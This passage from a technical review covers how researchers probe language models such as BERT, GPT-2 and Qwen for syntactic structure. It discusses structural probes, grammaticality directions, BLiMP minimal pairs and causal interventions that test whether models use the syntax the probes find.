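They then measured how closely the neighbours in two sets of sentences match. For each sentence in one set, they found its nearest neighbour, looked up the partners of these two sentences in the other set, and ranked how close the partners were compared with the other sentences there. The score is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if the partners are always nearest neighbours too. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means that the partners ranked about 300th on average.

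Sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 in every layer when the token vectors were joined end to end, and above 0.4 when they were averaged, which loses word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and lower again in the last. Structure is thus detectable in every layer, whereas shared meaning becomes prominent only after several layers. The two smaller models in the study, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, gave broadly similar results, although the peak for meaning came much earlier in Gemma.

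Removing the matching centroid lowered both kinds of similarity considerably. Removing the centroid of a randomly chosen structure or meaning usually lowered them less. The exception was structural similarity in the middle layers, where removing even the wrong structure's centroid had a strong effect, which Acevedo and colleagues could not explain.

In the cross-tests, removing the semantic centroid left structural similarity largely intact, and removing a random semantic centroid had about the same small effect. Removing the syntactic centroid significantly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, though by less than removing the semantic centroid did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structure, for example on where each noun stands relative to the verb. Removing a sentence's structure may therefore also remove information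 about who did what, whereas its structure can remain after its meaning is removed.

A second test does not show this asymmetry. A linear classifier had to name a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and a search had to place the correct paraphrase among the three sentences most similar to the original. The table gives the percentage correct at the best layer:

| Removed | DeepSeek-V3: structure | DeepSeek-V3: paraphrase | Qwen2-7B: structure | Qwen2-7B: paraphrase | Gemma-3-12B: structure | Gemma-3-12B: paraphrase |
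|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 | 82 | 91 | 86 | 55 |
| Semantic centroid | 85 | 66 | 82 | 66 | 86 | 42 |
| Syntactic centroid | 10 | 90 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 64 |

Again, removing meaning does not harm structure. But removing structure makes the paraphrase slightly easier to find in all three models, probably because the paraphrases deliberately use a different structure from the originals, which makes them look less similar until structure is removed.

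The drop in paraphrase similarity may reflect a loss of structure rather than a loss of meaning. Sentences with the same structure may tend to have paraphrases that also resemble one another in structure, since many active sentences are paraphrased as passive ones. Some of the similarity between the sentences and their paraphrases would then be structural, and removing the syntactic centroid would lower it even if every sentence kept its full meaning. The evidence that removing structure damages meaning is therefore weaker than the evidence that structure survives when meaning is removed.

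The near-total drop in the structure column is less impressive than it looks, because the subtraction makes each sentence vector perpendicular to the average for its own structure, the direction a classifier would most naturally use to recognise that structure. Other traces of the structure may remain. Choosing what to subtract also requires knowing each sentence's structure in advance. The procedure does not identify one region of the vector space that holds syntax for all sentences, which the structural probe's single map is meant to do.

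"Separable" here means that a sentence's syntactic and semantic centroids point in nearly unrelated directions, so subtracting one need not remove the other. After the researchers subtracted the overall average, the cosine similarity between the two centroids was only about 0.1. But together the centroids accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length, and the rest could still mix syntax and meaning.

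Acevedo and colleagues also define syntax as a sequence of parts of speech, but sentences with the same sequence can have different trees. In "I bought the shirt with pockets", the last phrase describes the shirt, while in "I washed the shirt with soap", it describes the washing. The researchers checked samples of their data and found that each sequence usually had one structure. This makes the averages cleaner, but it leaves out the sentences in which a reader needs meaning to find the tree, where a probe is most likely to use meaning too.

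The two centroids also develop at different times in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training. The syntactic centroid accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic centroid's share grew later and more slowly.

### Different distances for the same tree

Another approach tests whether finer differences in structure affect a probe when the dependency tree and most of the words stay the same. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, applied the structural probe to sentences with identical dependency parses but different structures under Minimalism, Chomsky's later theory of grammar. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in LLMs*, used the same approach and concluded that models capture richer structure than dependency trees show.

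*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* extended this work to 13 autoregressive models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank and applied them to 1,000 triples of questions:

- **Bare:** "What did she see him eat?", where the second verb is in its plain form
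- **Infinitival:** "What did she expect him to eat?", where "to" comes before that verb
- **Finite:** "What did she think he ate?", where the verb has its own tense and belongs to a full clause

They measured the probe's distance between "him" and "eat" (or "he" and "ate"), and between "what" and "him" (or "he"). In all three trees, by their analysis, the first pair is one link apart and the second is two. A probe that responded only to tree distance should give each pair the same distance in every version.

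It did not. The table gives the change from the bare version, as the range of the 13 models' medians over the layers where the change was statistically significant:

| Pair | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|
| "him" – "eat" | +0.08 to +0.31 | −0.29 to −0.10 |
| "what" – "him" | Positive in 10 models, near zero or slightly negative in 3 | +0.10 to +0.50 |

The average distances in the bare version were between 2 and 3, so these changes of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 amount to a modest 5–20%. In every model, "he" and "ate" were closer than the bare pair in most layers, and "him" and "eat" in the infinitival version were further apart. The shorter distance in the finite version appeared with all 20 embedded verbs in 11 models and with at least 18 in the other two, so it didn't depend on a few common word pairs.

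The researchers explain this with phases, a concept from Minimalism. A phase is a part of the sentence that the grammar builds and then largely closes off, so later steps can reach only its edge. "What" starts as the object of "eat" and moves to the front of the question, crossing one phase boundary in the bare version, two in the infinitival and three in the finite. This would explain why "what" is furthest from "he" in the finite version.

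For the other pair, the researchers add their own assumption that models place words in the same completed phase closer together. "He" and "ate" share a phase, the finite clause, that the other two versions lack.

That assumption makes the theory flexible. The analysis also puts a phase boundary between "he" and "ate", which should increase the distance between them, so the researchers must assume that the shared clause has the larger effect. Phase theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so a longer distance in the finite version would also have fit the theory. The researchers present phases as only one possible account.

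Simpler explanations account for much of the result. The infinitival version has an extra word, "to", between "him" and "eat", and structural probes are biased towards nearby words. The tree distance may also differ between the two versions. The Universal Dependencies guidelines for *xcomp* treat "them" as the object of "expect" in "We expect them to change their minds". By that rule, "him" is two links from "eat" in the infinitival version, while "he" is one link from "ate" in the finite version. A probe trained on Universal Dependencies ought therefore to give the infinitival pair a longer distance.

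The researchers checked their sentences with an automatic parser that uses a different annotation scheme, and assumed that the two schemes agree on these links. If the treebank also treats "him" as the object of "see" in the bare version, the annotation would also explain the shorter distance in the finite version.

However, the annotation does not explain the probe's distance between "what" and "him". Under the same guidelines, "what" is three links from "him" in the infinitival version and two links from "he" in the finite version, but the probe gave the finite pair the greater distance.

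The form of the pronoun may be responsible, though the study did not test this. Autoregressive models compute the vectors for "him" and "he" before they reach the embedded verb. At that point, "him" could be another object of the main verb, whereas "he" must begin a new clause. An ordinary clause boundary might then be enough to separate "he" from "what", without any role for phases.

The main verbs "see", "expect" and "think" also differ in meaning, so the researchers compared "What did she expect him to eat?" with "What did she expect he ate?". The infinitival pair was still further apart in all 13 models, with a median difference between 0.19 and 0.39. The meaning of the main verb cannot explain this, but the extra "to" and the annotation both can. "Expect" cannot occur in the bare version, so this control is less useful for testing the more surprising result, the shorter distance in the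 finite version. When the researchers compared finite sentences with "expect" to bare sentences with other verbs, the distance was slightly longer in the finite sentences in four of the 13 models.

### Swapping the main verb inside the model

The strongest evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another sentence. The researchers ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?", replaced the early-layer vector for "expect" with the one for "think" from the finite version, and measured the probe distances in later layers. They also did the reverse. The input words stayed the same, so an extra "to" or a change from "him" to "he" could not have caused any change in the distances.

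If the model represents the type of clause as the researchers suppose, inserting "think" should move "him" away from "what" and closer to "eat". Inserting "expect" into the finite sentence should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one of the two swaps worked as predicted in 11. The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. In two models, the distance between "him" and "what" changed in the wrong direction in both swaps, and in three others the distance between "him" and "eat" grew when it should have shrunk.

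Each figure is the largest significant change within three neighbouring layers, which the researchers chose because the original differences were strongest there. The effects therefore look larger than they would if averaged across the network.

As a control, the researchers swapped verbs that take the same type of clause, such as "think" and "claim", which changes the verb's meaning but not the structure it requires. The largest effect of these swaps in any model was 0.17. In most models it was below 0.1, and the direction was inconsistent. This control is the study's most direct evidence on whether syntax and meaning are separable, in the sense that the type of clause a verb takes can affect the probe's distances in a way that other differences in verb meaning do not.

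The patching results count against explanations based only on the wording of the sentence, but they don't favor phases over other grammatical explanations. The vector for "think" presumably encodes that a full clause will follow, while the vector for "expect" allows for an object and an infinitive. Any grammar that distinguishes these two patterns could explain why "him" moves closer to "eat". It is harder to explain with dependency trees alone why "what" moves in the opposite direction, but a boundary at the start of a finite clause would explain it.

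### A direction for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 look for a simpler property than a tree, which is whether a sentence is grammatical. An ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. Wang and colleagues give the example that people often produce errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", whereas a correct sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole may be very rare. If a model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood and plausibility, one direction in its vector space should track grammaticality and be only weakly related to the other two.

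Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a direction in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They averaged the final-token vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

θ = μ<sub>grammatical</sub> − μ<sub>ungrammatical</sub>

After centring the vectors, they classified a new sentence **x** as grammatical if θ·**x** was above zero. This method is less prone to mixing than a widest-gap classifier. In the four-pair example, the average linked pair is (2, 0) and the average unlinked pair is (−2, 0), so the difference between them lies entirely on the grammar axis. But if grammatical sentences in the training data were also more plausible on average, the difference between the averages would still reflect plausibility.

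Li and Kim first computed the direction from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested it on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentences, each targeting one point of English grammar. They counted a test as successful if accuracy was at least five percentage points higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was significant. The tests succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest, Qwen3-14B.

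They then tested whether the direction tracked probability instead of grammaticality by computing it from unusually probable ungrammatical sentences and unusually improbable grammatical ones. A direction that tracked probability should have failed at judging grammaticality, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Three further tests concerned plausibility and similar properties:

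- **Implausible sentences.** Li and Kim computed directions from plausible sentences and applied them to sentences whose verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.1 points.
- **Transfer.** Directions for grammaticality succeeded in 11% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests on grammar.
- **Removal.** Subtracting the directions for those other properties made almost no difference. Subtracting the average of other grammaticality directions reduced accuracy to chance, so different kinds of grammatical error seem to share a direction.

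The separation is incomplete. Li and Kim conclude that their directions mainly contain information about grammaticality, but also some about general acceptability. The directions are also weak classifiers. In the five models with the strongest results, they were right about 67% of the time in English, compared with 50% for guessing. A direction can be fairly independent of meaning and still contain only part of what a model represents about grammar.

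Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier, which reached higher accuracy but is more vulnerable to the mixing that Kumar and colleagues describe. Their results on probability agree with Li and Kim's. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with the model's probability for the same BLiMP sentences. But a separate linear probe on final-token vectors explained between 51% and 68% of the variation in probability. The vectors therefore contain both properties, and a probe can read one without simply reproducing the other.

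In these two studies, "separable" means that a direction for grammaticality generalises much better to new kinds of grammatical error than to implausible or improbable sentences. Nobody has yet connected this direction to the trees that structural probes recover. Li and Kim propose testing whether those probes fail on sentences that the direction classifies as ungrammatical, as one would expect if a model treats a sentence as ungrammatical because it has found no structure for it. They also plan to repeat their tests with made-up words.

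## Whether models use the structure that probes find

Even a probe that isolated syntax perfectly would only show that a model's vectors contain the tree, not that the model relies on it. Suppose a verb's vector has three numbers. The first two give the verb's place in the tree, and the third records whether its subject is plural. A probe could recover the verb's place from the first two numbers even if the later layers used only the third to choose between "bark" and "barks".

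Researchers look for signs that a model uses the structure a probe finds by comparing probe scores with the model's performance on grammar tests, or by changing the model's vectors and checking whether its predictions change.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and the other not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, as in the agreement tests on nonce sentences.

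*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, generated from templates written by linguists. The table gives examples with the accuracy of GPT-2 and individual people. Guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves | Many girls insulted herself | 99.6 | 97.5 |
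| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle | Aaron broken the unicycle | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what many waiters find | Brett knew that many waiters find | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The templates occasionally produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are then equally odd, so plausibility should not affect the result. Probability is still an imperfect guide to grammaticality. Li and Kim cite Katzir, who showed that a model that would probably pass such tests can rank a likely but ungrammatical continuation above a grammatical one.

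### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with higher probe scores also pass more BLiMP pairs. They used 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 autoregressive models, seven bidirectional models, including RoBERTa, and four versions of T5, which combines a bidirectional encoder with a decoder that generates text.

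They trained three probes on Penn Treebank sentences, with trees from an automatic parser:

- **The structural probe**, scored on UUAS.
- **The orthogonal structural probe**, which rotates the vectors and then rescales each axis, also scored on UUAS.
- **The head-word probe**, which picks each word's head from the other words in the sentence, scored on UAS.

Before training, they subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its vector at the layer they were probing, to reduce the influence of word meaning. In most such models, each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the subtraction leaves roughly what the layers added. But the layers may also add information about how well words fit together, the cue that worried Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, so these probes don't isolate syntax either.

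For each model they kept the probe from the layer that did best on the treebank and applied it to the acceptable sentence of every BLiMP pair. (They trained the orthogonal probe only on the structural probe's best layer.) They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × probe score

| Probe | Slope β<sub>1</sub> | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
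| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Based on the structural probe's slope, a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If the two scores were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The probe's score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R²).

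### The anaphor exception and the control probe

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of 13 grammatical phenomena, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", gave a significant result. The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (*p* = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (*p* = 0.002, adjusted R² 0.364). The head-word probe showed no such relationship. For subject-verb agreement, where one would expect the tree to matter a lot, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and not significant.

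A correlation could also arise because some models have better vectors, which would help both the probe and the model's own predictions. To check this, the researchers trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. These distances are not random, unlike the answers in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but they contain no information about the sentence's tree because GloVe vectors ignore context.

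The control probe's score nevertheless predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as "broke" and "broken", with a slope of 0.287 (*p* = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299). This result is about as strong as the structural probe's for anaphors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn that a single correlation between a probe and one phenomenon may be spurious.

The control probe doesn't explain the anaphor result, because it does not predict accuracy on anaphors and including it in the regression hardly changes the structural probe's slope (0.168). It casts doubt on the result only by showing that a probe without syntax can produce an equally strong correlation for at least one of the 13 phenomena. Anaphor agreement is also a poor phenomenon for comparing models, since even GPT-2 was almost perfect on it in 2019.

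### Finding the link and passing the pair

UUAS covers every link in a sentence, but a minimal pair may depend on just one. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates", a model needs to connect the verb with "prints". Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe recovered the critical link in pairs that the model passed and missed it in pairs that the model failed. They used four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject-verb agreement and two on filler-gap sentences. In three of the sets, the probe's result matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases for most models.

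That is close to what unrelated outcomes would produce, but a weak probe can also keep the match rate low. If a probe finds the link in 50% of sentences and the model passes 90% of pairs, the outcomes can match in at most 60% of cases, even if the model passes every pair whose link the probe found. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes tend to connect a verb with a nearer noun, which here would be "vase". Some mismatches may therefore occur because the probe misses a link that the model represents correctly.

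For each model, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model passed with that of sentences from pairs it failed. At least five models had a significantly higher average UUAS on the passed pairs in only 8 of the 67 sets.

### What a missing correlation can show

These results are a good reason not to rank models' grammatical ability by their probe scores, but they are weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and the R² for the structural probe implies a correlation of about 0.28. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so a 10-point gain in UUAS could still correspond to a 3-point gain on BLiMP. Many of the models also belong to the same families, such as GPT-2 and Llama, so they provide less independent evidence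 than 32 unrelated models would.

Even a true correlation of zero would not show that models do not use their trees. Suppose all 32 models used the tree to choose verb forms, but some stored it in a way that a linear map reads poorly. Their UUAS would then differ without matching differences in grammar. A strong correlation would not prove that models use their trees either, because larger models might have both clearer trees and better grammar without one causing the other. Changing the models' vectors would test use more directly, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this.

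### Changing a sentence's tree inside BERT

To intervene causally on a vector, researchers change it while the model is processing a sentence, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new output with the original. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used this kind of intervention in its verb-swapping experiment, but it measured the effect on later probe distances and did not test whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

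Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, measured the effect on BERT's predictions. They used sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the missing word should be "were". If she saw only the boy, "the dog" begins a new clause and the missing word should be "was". The experiment went as follows:

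1. They trained a probe on one layer of BERT-large, using 5,000 Penn Treebank sentences.
2. They ran the test sentence through BERT up to that layer and saved its vectors.
3. They chose one of the two trees and calculated how far the probe's output was from it.
4. They changed the vectors in small steps that reduced this error, leaving the probe itself unchanged.
5. They put the new vectors back into BERT, ran the remaining layers, and compared the probabilities of plural words, such as "were", and singular ones, such as "was".

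Step 4 is ordinary training in reverse. Training adjusts the probe to fit the vectors, whereas the intervention adjusts the vectors to fit the tree:

**z**′ ← **z**′ − η ∇<sub>**z**′</sub> *L*(*p*(**z**′), *s*′)

Here **z**′ is the set of altered vectors, *p* is the probe, *s*′ is the chosen tree, *L* measures the error and η is the step size.

They did this for 243 sentences at every layer. With a three-layer distance probe, intervening with the plural tree at layers 6 to 14, among others, significantly raised the probability of plural words. At layers 4 to 21, the plural tree raised that probability significantly more than the singular tree did. A second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. A tree in which the vet runs made adverbs like "suddenly" more likely, and a tree in which the dog scratches the vet made words that supply a new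 subject, like "she", more likely.

The linear distance probe also shifted the predictions in the right direction, though less than the probes with more layers. Interventions with the depth probe had no consistent effect. None of the probes consistently affected a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign that the question-answering model might not use syntax.

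Both trees were valid readings of the sentence, and each moved the predictions towards the words that fit it. Random damage to the vectors would not do that. But the probes learned from newspaper text, so they may have learned to detect meaning as well as syntax. Moving "dog" closer to "falling" could change BERT's information about what is falling as well as its information about the tree. So the experiment is better evidence that BERT uses the information the probe detects than that it uses syntax separately from meaning.

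### Syntax stored more than once

An intervention can also fail even though the model uses syntax. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) considers a vector that contains two copies of the same syntactic information. If the probe reads only the second copy and the later layers read only the first, the intervention changes only the second, so the predictions stay the same.

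They found signs of such duplication in BERT-base. They split each 768-number vector from the fourth layer in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half and 2.6 for the second (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but only 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information in one half was also in the other.

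Their solution was the dropout probe, which is trained with a random part of each vector hidden, so it can't depend on a single copy and learns to use all of them. An intervention then changes every copy, including those the model uses.

With 40% of each vector hidden during training, the depth probe clearly affected BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. It also affected the question-answering model, whose test items included "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", where the answer depends on whether "the men" belongs to the subject of "were". The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for phrases like "with the telescope".

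Dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering trees but better at changing the model's behaviour. The probe with the best parsing score may therefore not be the one that best captures the structure the model uses. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing UUAS with BLiMP accuracy.

Tucker and colleagues also tested the method on 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where the verb "were" shows that the answer is the keys. Moving the vectors towards the correct tree improved the question-answering model's answers. This gain is useful evidence because merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to make it more accurate.

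The interventions had no appreciable effect on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ambiguous test sentences, both models always answered yes, and no intervention changed the probabilities by more than one percentage point. On a second test set, one of the models was already 99% accurate, so supplying the correct tree could hardly have helped it. These models may not use syntax for this task, or they may use it in a form that the probes didn't detect.

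### Parse states in GPT-2

GPT-2 often has to predict the next word while the sentence's syntax tree is still undecided. For example, in "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left", or it may begin the next clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape et al., 2022) introduced probes for such unfinished structures.

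They borrowed the idea of a parser that works from left to right and keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either moves on to the next word or links the top two partial trees, in one direction or the other. The parse state is the stack at a given moment. After "party", the parser can link it to "left", which gives the first reading, or move on without a link, which leaves the second one open.

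Eisape and colleagues compared three probes for predicting these steps. The first used the structural probe's distances and depths, so that a short distance made a link more likely. The second gave the vectors of the top two words on the stack to a small neural network. The third used all the earlier words, without an explicit stack.

Eisape and colleagues then changed GPT-2's vectors to favour one parse state and measured the probability of each continuation. With the second probe, the predictions moved in the expected direction at several layers of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. The biggest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest model, where continuations like "went on" became about eight times as likely on average. They equate this with 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about twentyfold. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

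Interventions with the other two probes did not have the expected effect. This is a problem for the distance hypothesis, because one of them is the probe most similar to Hewitt and Manning's. In BERT, the linear distance probe did steer predictions, but less effectively than more complex probes. The evidence that models use some information about the parse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use squared distances in particular.

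### Interventions without a parsing probe

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) object that Eisape and colleagues' probe assumes a parsing mechanism that the model probably doesn't have. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without syntax trees to break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Pythia-70m, a small autoregressive model, they found features that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

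Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model gave a higher probability to a comma than to "was" as the next word or symbol. A comma makes the bill the thing signed, while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller made "was" more likely than the comma by turning the subject features on, turning the object features off, and adjusting the features for the ends of clauses. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

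The model also relied on features with no obvious connection to syntax, such as one that activates only on the word "the". In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, the features used to predict the next word overlapped by at most 0.2% with those used to answer questions about the same kind of sentence. Changing the syntactic features hardly affected the answers. A model can therefore use syntactic information for one task but hardly use it for another.

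Four of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between words, consistently connect verbs with their subjects. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend from the verb to the wrong noun in sentences like "The flower by the bed is". They then compared continuations that suit a flower ("blooming") with ones that suit a bed ("made"). On their scale, 1 means that the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the true subject.

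The effect was reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads when measured across all possible next words, but not when measured on only the two continuations. One explanation is again redundancy, since GPT-2 may have information about the subject elsewhere. The test covers only 48 sentences and one small model.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives more positive evidence. It describes edits to networks' internal representations meant to make sentences passive or change their tense. Edits that followed sentence structure usually produced the right output, while edits based only on word order usually failed.

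### How much of the research tests use

Interventions on models are still uncommon. *The Grammar of Transformers* reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 and found that only 19% used them, while the rest were purely observational.

Probing has become less common. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions, such as BERT, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The review links this to Belinkov's criticism of the method, though researchers were also turning to autoregressive models.

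Of the probing studies the review assessed, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate varied little between grammatical phenomena. In tests of behaviour, however, models do clearly better on agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers. The review takes this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' view that a probe's success does not reliably measure how a model uses syntax. It adds that the high success rate may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results.

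The evidence also comes from a narrow range of languages and models. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the individual results. English often uses word order to show grammatical roles that languages such as Russian show with case endings, so models may use different cues in those languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies interventions across several language families, but most of its languages, like English, have plenty of training text.
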